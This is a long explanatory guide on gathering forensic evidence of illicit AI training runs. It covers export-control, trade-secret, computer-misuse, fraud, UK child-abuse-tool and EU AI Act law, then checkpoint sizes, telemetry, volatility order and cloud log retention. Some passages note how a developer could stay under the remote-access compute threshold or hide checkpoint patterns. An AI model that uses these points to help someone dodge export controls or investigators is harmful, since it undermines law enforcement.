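# Forensic Evidence of Illicit AI Development: Preserving Cloud Logs, Containers and Blockchain Records for Prosecution

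## What is illicit AI development, and which laws can it break?

Illicit AI development means building an AI model by illegal means or for an illegal purpose. The developer may have obtained chips in breach of export controls, run the work on somebody else's cloud account, copied code or a finished model from an employer, or set out to build a tool for crime. The mathematics and most of the software are the same as in a lawful project, which makes investigation difficult because very little inside the machine is illegal in itself. Legality usually depends on facts outside the machine, such as who owned the account, where the customer's parent company has its headquarters, and what an exporter knew when the servers shipped.

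### What a training run needs

A training run is the computation that produces or changes a model, from the first load of data to the last saved file. A program repeatedly feeds the model data, measures how far its outputs are from the desired ones, and adjusts millions or billions of internal numbers, called weights, to reduce the error. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the training data, the chips it was trained on or the people who built it. At two bytes each, the seven billion weights of a small language model take up about 14 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. Developers often start from existing weights and adjust them for a new task. This is called fine-tuning, and it also counts as a training run, as does distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another.

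Long training runs crash, so developers regularly save a checkpoint, a file with the current weights and the state the program needs to resume.

Training an AI system takes specialised chips (GPUs, mostly Nvidia's), data, code, money and people who can keep a cluster working. Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues (2026), in *FALC*, catalogued the traces left by each stage of an AI system's life. Third parties hold many of these traces. Renting hardware leaves contracts, payments and usage logs. Buying a dataset leaves records of negotiations and payment, and using crowd workers to label data leaves calls for participation. The researchers deliberately put the stages in no fixed order, because an investigator who relied on one might skip a stage that seems unrelated to the suspected crime.

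Machine records make up much of the rest. A cloud audit log is the provider's record of who made each request, what it was for, when it was made and from which address. A data-access log is an optional, more detailed record of individual reads and writes of stored files. Telemetry means regular measurements from the hardware, such as GPU use, network traffic and power. Training programs often start from a container image, which is a read-only package of files, and a container is a running copy of that image. A package manifest lists the software packages and versions a program uses.

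The terms "hash" and "chain of custody" come from forensics. A hash is a short fingerprint that software computes from a file. Changing even one bit of the file changes the hash, so two matching hashes taken a year apart show that the file is still the same. Hashes don't show where the file came from, so for that a court looks to the chain of custody, the record of who held a piece of evidence, when, and what they did to it.

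The numbers used here come from an invented case. Someone used 64 rented H100 GPUs in a research account for 19 days to train a model with seven billion weights on one trillion tokens (a token is a fragment of text, often a short word). Investigators discovered the run 75 days after it ended. The size of a run is its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, which a common rule of thumb puts at six per weight per token. This run therefore took about 6 × 7 billion × 1 trillion = 4.2 × 10²² FLOP, which is small by 2026 standards.

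### No general offence

Most countries have no general offence of training a model without permission. Prosecutors rely on other laws, most of which predate the technology, and the evidence they need depends on which law they use. Proof that a training run took place is never enough on its own, and some charges don't require it. For example, an employee who steals model weights commits the offence by copying them, even if they never use them.

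### Export controls

In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which goods need a licence for which destinations and users. To convict someone under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, prosecutors must prove that BIS controls the item, that the defendant exported, re-exported or transferred it (or attempted or conspired to), that the transaction needed a licence and had none, and that the defendant acted wilfully, which broadly means knowing that the conduct was unlawful. The maximum sentence is 20 years in prison. BIS can also impose civil penalties without proving wilfulness.

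AI chips are usually easy to classify. BIS rates a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, 2026) defines as twice the chip's rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second, times the bit length of the numbers. The doubling converts steps into ordinary operations, since each step is a multiplication plus an addition. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 989 × 16 = 15,824. The choice of precision hardly changes the result because, as Del Sozzo observes, halving the bit length usually doubles the speed. The think tank IFP puts the H100 at almost ten times the control threshold, which is consistent with the 1,600 TPP at which BIS has controlled densely built chips.

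US export controls long treated renting the same chip differently from buying it. The law firm Wiley Rein, in its alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), traces the gap to a BIS advisory opinion of January 2009, reaffirmed in 2014, that supplying computing capacity through the cloud was not an export. A Chinese company could therefore rent, in a third country, chips that nobody could ship to it without a licence. Shipping them to the company's own site in that country also required a licence, because the requirement follows the headquarters of the company and of its ultimate parent, as BIS (2026) reminded exporters in guidance of 31 May.

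Even then, the purpose of the training could close the gap. In a May 2025 policy statement, BIS (2025) warned that supplying chips to a cloud provider may need a licence if the supplier has "knowledge" that the provider will use them to train models for a party headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country, and that the model will serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The warning also covers any "U.S. person" who supports such training, by contract or as an employee. BIS defines training in nearly the terms used above, as feeding in large quantities of data while optimisation algorithms evaluate and improve the program's output. The statement sets no minimum size for a training run, so one as small as the example case could fall under it. But prosecutors would then have to prove what the model was for and who knew, which is much harder.

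### The remote-access rule of November 2026

A new rule, 15 CFR 744.24, took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop customers from using data centres in third countries to get round limits on physical shipments. Anyone searching the documents will find "Super Intelligence" or "SI" where older texts use "AI", because an executive order changed the term.

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if the supplier has "knowledge" that they are destined for a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will provide a significant volume of computing power to certain entities. These are entities headquartered in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. According to Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves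 to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, the group has more than 20 countries, including China, Cuba, Iran and North Korea. A separate part of the rule requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a raised risk of diversion, but excludes companies headquartered in the United States that meet reporting conditions. Johnson cites reports that some of the chips in deals worth $12 billion between Nvidia and the Chinese company Megaspeed may have ended up in China.

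"Significant" has a number. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives it as more than 12,000,000 TPP in aggregate. In H100s:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758.3

So 758 GPUs stay just under the threshold, and 759 exceed it. The 64 GPUs in the example case total 64 × 15,824 = 1,012,736 TPP, which on its own is roughly 8% of the threshold.

Sites that fall below the threshold individually could exceed it together. The threshold applies to a single data centre or to "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities on a common network that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data so that they operate as one. Twelve clusters like the one in the example (768 GPUs) would exceed the threshold if they were linked in this way, and an investigator would need network records and scheduling logs from all of them to show it.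 It is less clear how to add up customers' use. BIS writes of computing power for "an entity", in the singular, while Morrison Foerster writes of companies in the plural. If only one customer's use counts, a data centre could serve a dozen unrelated Chinese firms and stay below the threshold with each. Morrison Foerster lists how aggregation would work among the points on which industry should send comments.

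TPP also measures capacity regardless of how long the hardware runs. The 64 GPUs could do in about 225 days what 758 GPUs do in 19, without getting any closer to the threshold. A developer who is willing to wait can therefore complete a fairly large run while staying below it.

Much of the argument in court would be about "knowledge". A&O Shearman's *AI Diffusion Rule Rescinded* summarises this as covering both actual knowledge and reason to know. It also includes awareness of a high probability, and Hughes Hubbard's *BIS Lays Groundwork for More High Probability Based Enforcement* expected the agency to rely on that form of knowledge after the 2025 guidance. Exporters may not "self-blind", as BIS puts it, by declining to ask. In its due-diligence guidance, BIS tells them to obtain a certificate that names the parties and the end use and includes a promise not to pass the chips on for restricted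 military-intelligence or weapons purposes. The certificate can help an exporter who checked it in good faith, and it is damaging for a customer who lied on it. Knowledge determines whether the supplier needed a licence, but a criminal charge also requires wilfulness.

A sale that was lawful when it was made can become a violation later. If a data centre starts to supply significant computing power to a customer in the restricted group, its owner or operator, or another party making the transfer, must then obtain a licence. Morrison Foerster notes that this applies even to a company that had no part in the original sale. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days from the effective date, until 17 February 2027. Commercial recommender systems, the software that picks products or posts for a user, are exempt. A suspect could therefore claim that the GPUs were running a recommender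 system, and investigators can check that claim against the container images and training code.

The date of the conduct will matter for some time, because the US Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws. If investigators discovered the example case on 5 December 2026, the run would have begun 94 days earlier, on 2 September, before the rule existed. Morrison Foerster reports that BIS also makes "contestable assertions" in the rule about the legality of older data-centre arrangements. A defendant would have a good answer to those assertions in the 2009 opinion.

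The same rule formally removes the export classification for model weights (ECCN 4E091), which the Biden administration created in January 2025. Carrying weights abroad no longer breaches that control, though an end-use control may still apply. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which allows H200-class chip sales to China to be licensed case by case, requires customer checks to guard against unauthorised remote access. Investigators can request the records of those checks as evidence.

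BIS's *Part 762* requires exporters to keep records for five years from the latest of the export, any known re-export, transfer or diversion, or the end of the transaction. The duty covers contracts, correspondence, notes, memoranda, financial records and other records pertaining to the transaction, but the list does not mention GPU telemetry or cloud audit logs. An investigator can therefore expect to find the purchase order years later, but should not count on finding logs of what the servers did. Once BIS or another agency requests a record, even informally, nobody may destroy it without that agency's written permission. People outside the United States who fall under the duty must also produce their records. These rules are from the June 2026 text, which the November rule amends, so a case about later conduct needs the current version.

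Bills before Congress in December 2026 would go further, but none of them is law. The November rule requires a licence to ship or transfer chips. The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS express authority over remote access to controlled items. BIS could then regulate the act of logging in, which would make remote customers much easier to prosecute. The bill was awaiting action in the Senate Banking Committee when Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* appeared. Broader bills on frontier AI would impose duties on the developers of the largest models and place them under a federal regulator.

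### Theft of trade secrets

Model weights, training code and the settings of a training run can all be trade secrets. Under US federal law (18 U.S.C. § 1832), prosecutors must prove that the information had economic value because outsiders did not know it, and that the owner took reasonable measures to keep it secret. They must also prove that the defendant knowingly took, copied or received it without authority, meant to benefit someone other than the owner, and intended or knew that the owner would suffer harm. A separate offence, economic espionage (§ 1831), covers theft that the defendant intended or knew would benefit a foreign government, and carries a maximum prison sentence of 15 years instead of ten. Prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with both offences.

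Part of this proof is that the owner took reasonable measures to keep the weights secret. The best evidence of this is the owner's own access settings and data-access logs, and an owner who let every contractor download the weights will struggle to prove it. Published weights are not secret, so a hash that matches an open release may clear a suspect.

US trade-secret law is a poor fit for distillation, in which a developer sends millions of questions to a public model and trains on the answers. The developer copies no file, and the law excludes reverse engineering from its definition of improper means. The provider's terms of service may forbid distillation, but breaking them is ordinarily a matter for a civil suit unless the developer used false identities or stolen accounts to get the answers.

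### Unauthorised access and fraud on the cloud provider

People who break into cloud accounts have often used them to mine cryptocurrency, and the charges for that also apply to training AI models. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (18 U.S.C. § 1030) makes it an offence to knowingly access a computer without authorisation, with intent to defraud, and thereby obtain something of value. This doesn't apply if the only thing obtained is the use of the computer and that use is worth no more than $5,000 in a year. The example case involves 64 GPUs for 19 days, or 29,184 GPU-hours, which would exceed that limit at any price above about 17 cents per GPU-hour, and H100s have rented for more than a dollar an hour.

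Whether the access was unauthorised is a harder question. It plainly was if the password was stolen. A researcher who used a valid login for a forbidden project may not have violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, because of *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). The Supreme Court held that a police officer who searched a licence-plate database in exchange for money had not violated the Act, because he was entitled to use the database, whatever his motive. The example case involves a research account, so the charge may depend on the account's permission settings on the day the run started.

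If a customer lied to get the machines, prosecutors could charge fraud instead. Federal wire fraud (18 U.S.C. § 1343) requires a scheme to obtain money or property through materially false statements, an intent to defraud, and an interstate or foreign electronic communication. In *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld the fraud convictions of contractors who had won work by a false promise, without requiring the government to prove that they meant to cause a net loss. Prosecutors could apply the same reasoning to a front company that paid in full but lied about who would use the GPUs. They would still have to persuade a court that computing time is "property" and that the lie mattered to the provider's decision.

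In English law, the Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires unauthorised access to a program or data and knowledge that the access was unauthorised. The Fraud Act 2006 makes it an offence to obtain services dishonestly, but only if the defendant did not pay in full. The Act's separate offence of fraud by false representation can apply even if the defendant paid in full.

### Tools made to generate child abuse images

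The law can prohibit the model itself. The Crime and Policing Bill, which the UK government introduced in February 2025, contains an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying a program or electronic information made or adapted to create child sexual abuse images, punishable by up to five years in prison. Model weights are electronic information, and fine-tuning is a way of adapting them. The prosecution would need to prove what the tool was made or adapted for, so the most important evidence is the training data, the labels and the developer's test outputs. The wording does not obviously cover a general image model that someone could misuse.

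The offence can apply only to conduct after Parliament has enacted it and it has come into force, so a prosecutor has to establish the commencement date before charging anyone. A charge for earlier conduct has to rest on images. The Protection of Children Act 1978 already covers making and distributing indecent pseudo-photographs of children, including realistic computer-made ones. Under that Act, the generated pictures are evidence of the offence, while the model that produced them only helps to show who made them and how.

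### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is regulatory law, so breaching its duties on general-purpose models leads to fines and orders rather than a criminal record. It is relevant here because it lets officials demand records about training.

The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation that covers the training process, data, computing power and training time. Under Article 91, the European Commission can demand this documentation and further information. Under Article 92, it can evaluate the model itself, which may include access to source code. A provider that ignores a demand, or responds with incorrect or misleading information, risks a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission has had enforcement powers since August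 2026. For AI systems classed as high-risk, national market surveillance authorities can also demand access to training data and, under stricter conditions, source code.

A covert training run may not trigger any of these duties. The Commission's guidelines use 10²³ FLOP as an indicative floor for a general-purpose model, and the example case, at 4.2 × 10²², is less than half of that. The presumption of "systemic risk", which brings the heaviest duties, starts above 10²⁵ FLOP, about 240 times the compute in the example. The Act also does not cover most research and development until the model is put on the market. A developer who trains in secret may therefore have broken none of these duties unless they release a model in the EU, at which point they must have the documentation ready.

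### Matching the laws to the evidence

| Law | Logs and telemetry | Containers, code and model files | Payments and contracts | Witnesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls on chips | Location of the servers; addresses from which users connected | Drivers and settings that identify the chip model | Purchase orders, shipping papers, end-user certificates | What the exporter knew about the buyer |
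| Remote-access rule (15 CFR 744.24) | Number of GPUs per customer; links between sites | Whether the work was training or an exempt recommender system | Customer's ultimate parent; date the service began | What sales and compliance staff knew, and when |
| Trade secrets | Who downloaded the files, and when | Hashes or code that match the owner's | Confidentiality agreements; money from a rival or a foreign state | Value of the secret; how the owner guarded it |
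| Unauthorised access | Logins, addresses, permissions in force | Programs that the intruder installed | Value of the GPU-hours | Account owner, on who had permission |
| Fraud on a cloud provider | Actual use, compared with the stated use | Purpose of the workload | False names, unpaid bills, front companies | Provider's staff, on whether the lie mattered |
| Tools for child abuse images (UK) | Dates of fine-tuning; who ran it | Weights, training data, labels, test outputs | Sales or subscriptions | Buyers, collaborators, forensic examiners |
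| EU AI Act (regulatory) | Computing power and training time | Technical documentation; version placed on the market | Distribution and licensing deals in the EU | Provider's staff, on the training process |

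## What traces does a training run leave, and which disappear first?

A training run leaves records with many parties, and how long each record lasts depends mostly on who holds it. Data in memory is lost when the machines stop. The developer can delete stored files at any time, but not the payment firm's records or the cloud provider's invoices.

### From the account to the last checkpoint

In the example case, the training run lasts from 2 to 21 September 2026 and is discovered on 5 December. The table covers the run in chronological order.

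| Step | Trace | Holder |
|---|---|---|
| Opening the research account | Name, email, network address at sign-up, stated purpose | Cloud provider; university or funder |
| Paying | Card or bank details; invoices for 29,184 GPU-hours | Payment firm; cloud provider |
| Starting the servers | Audit log entries | Cloud provider |
| Fetching the container image | Time, account, network address, hash of the image | Image host |
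| Installing packages | Time, package and version; package manifest | Package host; customer |
| Loading the data | Access requests; about 4 TB of incoming data | Dataset's owner; cloud provider |
| Training | GPU use and power; graphs of the model's error | Cloud provider; power supplier; experiment-tracking service |
| Saving checkpoints | Large writes at regular intervals; the files themselves | Cloud provider; customer |
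| Copying out the weights | Outgoing transfer of about 14 GB | Cloud provider; whoever received it |

Account records are the easiest to get. Microsoft holds a customer's name, email address, network address at registration, connection history and card details. According to Microsoft's *Law Enforcement Requests Report*, the company will consider disclosing these in response to a subpoena or court order. Customers' own files get more protection, but AWS's *Data Privacy FAQs* do not count the names and tags that customers give to their cloud resources as customer content. If a researcher named a cluster after the model it was training, investigators may be able to obtain that name more easily than the model itself.

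At two dollars per GPU-hour, the run would have cost about $58,000. The payment firm can tell investigators who paid, but not what the machines computed. If the researcher used a grant of free computing time, no payment firm was involved, and investigators should look for the grant application instead.

Image hosts can hold precise download records. Docker, which runs a large public library of container images, gives customers a usage report that lists the hour of each download, the account and access token, the network addresses, and the hash of the image. But people can download public images without logging in, which leaves no account name. The developer may also have used another host, such as Nvidia's catalogue.

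Package hosts keep much less information about their users. In March and April 2023 the US Justice Department served three subpoenas on PyPI, the main public host of Python packages, for data that included the network addresses that had downloaded certain users' packages. PyPI (2023) says it keeps no download logs with those addresses. It has recorded the account name and network address behind every change to a package since 2002, so it can help identify publishers but not downloaders. *Analyzing PyPI package downloads*, in the Python Packaging User Guide, describes a public log of the time, package, version and installer for each download. An example query counts 26 million downloads of one testing tool in 30 days, or about ten a second. A match in time on a popular package therefore proves nothing, but a match to the minute on a rarely downloaded one could support other evidence.

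One trillion tokens of training data, stored as four-byte numbers, take up 4 TB. If some of the data came from a restricted dataset on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data, the dataset's owner may know the suspect's name. According to Hugging Face's *Gated datasets*, the owner can download a list of everyone who asked for access, with their user name, full name, email address and time of request. Datasets are open by default, so most have no such list.

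The best record of the run itself is the telemetry. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes 55 days of telemetry from a cluster of 504 Nvidia GPUs that was training a language model with 102 billion weights. The monitoring system sampled each server every 30 seconds. Five companies ran the cluster and pooled their measurements. They needed the pooled measurements when loading the data took more than eight hours instead of a few minutes, because no company could find the cause in its own records. Investigators will rarely find records already pooled, and will have to collect them from each company and align the timestamps themselves.

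The gap between a crash and the restart could also help an investigator judge whether somebody was watching the run, and at what hours. Lablup, which was measuring recovery times, found that when its software restarted a crashed run automatically, the gap was nearly always 10 or 11 minutes. When people restarted it by hand, the median gap was two minutes, but some gaps lasted up to seven hours.

The electricity supplier's records are of limited use when the GPUs are in a large data centre, because the supplier's meter covers the whole site. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 64 of them draw about 45 kilowatts, or roughly 20 megawatt-hours over 19 days. In a 50-megawatt data centre, that is less than 0.1% of the load. Meter readings are much more useful if the developer has put the GPUs in a private warehouse.

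Many developers also send their measurements to an outside service to follow the model's error from a browser. Kempner Institute's *Weights & Biases* explains that logging in to one such service from the command line saves an access key in a file in the user's home directory on the training machine. An investigator who finds the key learns of another company to contact.

### Why checkpoints stand out

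A checkpoint is much larger than the model it contains, because resuming a run takes more than the weights. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMTailor*, break down what developers usually save. The program calculates with 16-bit weights (2 bytes each) but keeps a more precise 32-bit copy (4 bytes). The optimiser, which is the algorithm that adjusts the weights, also keeps two running averages for every weight (4 bytes each). For the example case:

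7 billion × (2 + 4 + 4 + 4) bytes = 98 GB

The estimate of 14 bytes per weight fits real files well. Sun and colleagues measured 112.47 GB for a checkpoint of Llama 3.1 8B, which has about 8.03 billion weights, and the estimate gives 112.4 GB. *BitSnap* (2025) gives 2.3 TB for a model with 175 billion weights, or about 13 bytes each.

Running the model requires only the 14 GB of 16-bit weights. The rest of the checkpoint is useful only for further training, and *DataStates-LLM* (2026) notes that training cannot restart successfully without the optimiser state. Optimiser state on a suspect's storage is therefore hard to explain as part of a model that somebody merely downloaded to use.

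A search for a single 98 GB file would probably fail, because a checkpoint is often split across several files. In a common arrangement described by Sun and colleagues, each GPU writes its own share of the optimiser state, and the weights go into one combined file. The example case would produce 64 files of about 1.3 GB and one of 14 GB, and investigators could count the equal-sized files to find the number of GPUs. Large runs can split a checkpoint into hundreds or thousands of files, according to *Understanding LLM Checkpoint/Restore I/O Strategies and Patterns* (2025). Investigators should therefore add up the sizes of all files written within about a minute of each other.

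Developers normally save the model after a fixed number of training steps, and each step takes about the same time, so the writes come at regular intervals. Lablup identified 523 saves by looking for moments when the cluster wrote more than 20 GB a second. In the main phase of training, the median interval was 133.5 minutes, with a standard deviation of 5.4 minutes. GPU use stayed above 99% except during saves, when it dipped. When the developers switched to longer passages of text, the interval changed to 199 minutes and later to 81.5 minutes, so a change in the interval can help date a change in the training settings.

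Saving a checkpoint every 133.5 minutes, the example run would have made about 205 saves and written 20 TB. Deleting old checkpoints during the run would keep storage use small, but any counters of data written would still have recorded the full 20 TB.

This pattern is a good reason to look closer, but it doesn't prove that anyone trained a model. Scientists also save checkpoints of long simulations, which one would expect to find in a research account. Lablup already knew that its cluster was training a model, so its method didn't have to distinguish training from simulation. A developer can also disguise the pattern. Sun and colleagues cut the total size of a run's checkpoints by a factor of 4.3 by saving some layers of the model less often. Saving at irregular times would also slow training little, since saving took up less than 1% of training time on Lablup's cluster.

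### Which evidence can investigators analyse?

Staeves and colleagues drew up their catalogue of traces, the Forensic AI Life Cycle, because investigators often do not know what to look for in an AI system. They compared 20 existing descriptions of how people build such systems, then regrouped the steps by the evidence that each one leaves. The result has seven stages:

- governance and quality assurance, which runs through all the others
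- data acquisition
- data preparation
- model development
- model integration, where developers build the model into a larger product
- deployment
- use

A covert training run falls mainly under model development. For that stage, the researchers list the final model, checkpoints, any base model the developer started from, training parameters, training metrics (such as the model's error over time), the training framework and tools, the model code, the hardware, and files made to speed up training. They also list provenance markings, such as an odd piece of data that some companies make a model memorise so they can recognise the model later.

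Staeves and colleagues then asked whether investigators could obtain and analyse each kind of evidence. Obtaining it was never the main difficulty, because an AI system is a computer program and leaves files in the same places as other programs. Analysis was much harder for evidence close to the model. Established methods can handle contracts, payments, access logs and audit results, but the team found that every question they posed about model development, including what a model is for and whether somebody stole it, needs new methods. Nobody can reliably work back from a model's behaviour to what its developer intended. The researchers conclude that investigators should usually start with ordinary documents and often leave the model as a last resort.

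That advice is sensible for an export-control case, where the dispute is mostly about machines, dates and customers, but it is less helpful when the weights themselves are the stolen property or the illegal tool. The rating for model theft also seems too pessimistic for simple cases, since existing methods can identify an exact copy by its matching hash. Cases are harder when the thief has trained the model further, because investigators then need tests of the model's origin. Even if investigators analyze the weights last, they should copy them early, because the weights may be gone later.

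Investigators also need the surrounding records to name a suspect. Edwards, McCullough and colleagues (2022), in *On Exploring the Sub-domain of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Model Forensics*, point out that a model file contains none of the programmer's code. Methods that identify programmers by coding style therefore can't be used on the file, so investigators have to connect it to a person through logins, payments and devices.

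The life cycle has had little testing. Staeves and colleagues derived it from the literature and stopped adding to the list once at least three relevant publications had led to no changes. They then tried it on one investigation, into the 2018 crash in which an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. All 30 pieces of AI-related evidence in the public file fitted somewhere in the life cycle, but 26 were governance records, such as the seat-belt policy and the rules on drug tests, and none came from model development. The test therefore shows very little about whether the list is complete for a training run. They also left out deliberate destruction of evidence, a serious gap for covert runs, so investigators should add deletion logs and backup records to the list.

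### How much can investigators reach?

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) sorts investigations by what the investigator can access. With white-box access, investigators have the weights, the training data and the records of how the developer made the model. With grey-box access, they have logs and configuration files from a deployed system, but not the weights or the training data. With black-box access, they can only observe the system's inputs, outputs and their timing.

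The researchers illustrate this with an invented financial assistant that steers clients towards a fraudulent product. The company that made the model can trace the behaviour to poisoned training data with high confidence. The firm that uses the assistant can reconstruct part of what happened from its logs. A regulator who sees only the outputs can show that the assistant behaves badly, but not why.

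In the example case, a cloud provider that spots the training run starts with something like grey-box access, because it has logs and telemetry but is not normally free to read the customer's files. Police with a warrant for the storage could get white-box access, unless the developer encrypted the files and kept the key. Someone who has only used the finished model through a website has black-box access and cannot observe any of the training. Access can improve during a case, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun accept that investigators often get only fragments, such as the weights without the training data.

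### The order of volatility

An order of volatility ranks evidence by how soon it disappears, so that investigators know what to collect first. Dehghantanha and Homayoun adapted the traditional ranking to AI systems. Their nine layers, starting with the shortest-lived, are:

1. accelerator memory (the memory on the GPUs)
2. the context window, meaning the text that the model receives with a request
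3. network and tool traffic in transit
4. the servers' main memory
5. logs of requests and responses
6. the document stores from which the system retrieves information
7. records of what AI agents did
8. checkpoints and weights
9. training data and the history of how the developer made the model

The longest-lasting evidence is often the hardest to reach. Weights and training data can last for years and may best explain what went wrong, but the developer usually holds them, and the people first affected by an incident are outsiders. The shortest-lived evidence is often available only if somebody was already recording it.

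This order suits a deployed assistant whose developer wants to keep the model. In a covert training run the developer is the suspect, and has every reason to delete the weights from rented storage. A ranking for training runs should therefore look different:

| Order | Evidence from a training run | Place in the original order | What destroys it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Traffic between the servers | 3 | Passes at once unless somebody is capturing it |
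| 2 | GPU memory: current weights and optimiser state | 1 | End of the training program |
| 3 | Main memory: running programs, keys, cached data | 4 | Shutdown of the servers |
| 4 | Files inside containers and on temporary local disks | Not listed | Removal of the container; return of the servers |
| 5 | Checkpoints, code and prepared data in rented storage | 8 and 9 | A command from the developer; automatic clean-up |
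| 6 | The provider's logs and telemetry | 5 | Expiry of the retention period |
| 7 | Invoices, payments and contracts | Not listed | Routine disposal, usually after years |
| 8 | Private copies of the weights; public source datasets | 8 and 9 | Possibly nothing |

An ordinary training run has no real counterpart to context windows or document stores. AI agent records matter if the developer used a coding agent to set up the job. They belong with the container files or the rented storage, depending on where the agent saved them.

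GPU memory ranks one place lower in volatility during training than in a deployed assistant, where it holds the working state of a request and the next request may overwrite it. During training it holds the weights for all 19 days, and each step changes them only slightly, so a copy from any moment would in principle contain a usable model. Traffic between the servers disappears immediately. It makes sense to skip it here, although Dehghantanha and Homayoun advise collecting the most volatile evidence within reach first, because the volume is enormous and the telemetry already shows that the servers were exchanging data.

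Stopping a container does not necessarily clear the server's main memory, although shutting down the server does. On Lablup's cluster, each server copied its part of a checkpoint into a reserved area of main memory before sending it to storage, and reused the same area for the next save. That area may therefore still hold the server's part of the latest checkpoint. Lablup also found signs that data cached during one session was still in memory when the next one started.

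Files inside a container are more easily lost. When a run failed on Lablup's cluster, the system destroyed the container, but the checkpoints survived because they were on separate storage. A script or command history that existed only in the container would have been lost. After several crashes, the last container may hold little from the first day.

Weights appear twice in the new order because where a copy is stored affects how long it lasts and how easily investigators can obtain it. A court can reach copies in rented storage, but the developer can easily delete them. A copy on a memory stick could last for decades without investigators ever finding it. Payments and invoices are an exception to Dehghantanha and Homayoun's observation because they are durable and fairly easy to obtain, but they are poor evidence of what the machines were doing.

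In the example case, investigators arrived 75 days after the run ended. If the customer returned the servers on time, everything in the first four rows of the table is gone. The provider's logs may be close to expiring, and the checkpoints exist only if the developer left them in storage. The investigators should first send the cloud provider a preservation request, a legal demand to keep existing data while they seek an order to disclose it. They can contact the payment firm later, because it will almost certainly still have its records next month.

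## Which cloud logs record a training run, and how are they kept from expiring?

The rented servers are gone, so cloud logs may be the only machine records left of the example run. No single log covers a whole training run, so investigators have to combine several. Some of the most useful logs exist only if the customer switched them on.

### What each record shows

An audit log records each request to the cloud, such as starting a server, creating a user or changing a permission. Each entry shows who made the request, when and from where, and normally also the settings and whether the request succeeded. Most of a training run's entries come from its first hours, when somebody sets up storage, permissions and GPU servers, and from the shutdown. In between, the cluster can train for days without adding an entry, because computation inside a server doesn't require requests to the cloud.

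A data-access log can cover those days. The example run saved about 205 checkpoints of 65 files each, so a complete log would record about 13,325 file writes (205 × 65) at regular intervals, along with the account's reads of the training data. The log covers only files in the provider's object storage, which programs reach by sending requests over the network. Many clusters save checkpoints to an attached disk or a shared file system first, and the log does not record those writes.

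Sign-in logs record when somebody logged in, from which address and often on what device. For a research account, the university may hold these logs instead of the cloud provider, because staff often log in through the university's own system. Network flow logs record which addresses exchanged traffic, when, and how many bytes, but not the contents. A 14 GB transfer to an outside address is consistent with somebody copying out the weights, but a dataset of the same size would look identical.

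Billing records are less detailed but last longer. Eight servers with eight GPUs each, running for 19 days, appear on the invoice as 3,648 server-hours of one machine type. Requests for a higher quota can be more revealing. Providers limit how many GPUs a new account can start. AWS counts the limit in virtual processors, and a server with eight H100s has 192. The customer would have needed 8 × 192 = 1,536 and would probably have had to explain the request. If the explanation was false, it could also support a fraud charge.

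### What the providers keep by default

According to AWS's *Working with CloudTrail event history*, CloudTrail, AWS's audit-logging service, keeps a history of the past 90 days in every AWS account. Customers cannot edit this history or switch it off. But it leaves out reads and writes of stored files, and each search covers only one account and one Region (AWS's term for a group of data centres in one area). GPUs are often scarce, so a suspect may start servers in whichever Region has them available. An investigator who searches only the account's usual Region could miss the run.

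AWS tells customers who want to keep records for more than 90 days to create a trail, which delivers log files to their own storage. The files stay there until somebody deletes them.

Google Cloud keeps its basic record, the Admin Activity logs, for much longer. Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs overview* says that it always writes these logs, which cover changes to servers and permissions, and that customers cannot disable them. Data-access logs are off by default for every service except BigQuery, its database for large-scale analysis, according to Google Cloud's *Best practices for Cloud Audit Logs*. Because data-access logs cost money, honest customers also have a reason to leave them off.

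Google Cloud normally puts data-access logs in a separate store that keeps them for 30 days unless the customer changes the setting. Any log store that a customer creates has the same default. The 400 days of audit-log retention that Google Cloud advertises at no extra cost is easy to misread as covering these logs, because the same sentence mentions data access.

| Provider | On by default | Customer must switch on | Retention |
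|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | Changes to servers, users and permissions; console sign-ins | Trails; reads and writes of stored files; network flow logs | 90 days for the default history; no fixed limit for a trail's files |
| Google Cloud | Changes to servers and permissions; system events; data access for BigQuery | Data access for other services; network flow logs | 400 days for changes and system events; 30 days for most other logs, unless the customer changes it |
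| Microsoft Azure | Changes to resources; sign-ins | Reads and writes of stored files; network flow logs; export to longer storage | 90 days for changes; 7 days for sign-ins, or 30 with a paid licence |

The Azure periods are those Microsoft published in 2025. Investigators should look up all these figures again when a case begins and save a dated copy of the provider's documentation, because defaults change. In December 2017, for example, AWS extended CloudTrail's default history from seven days to 90 (AWS, 2017).

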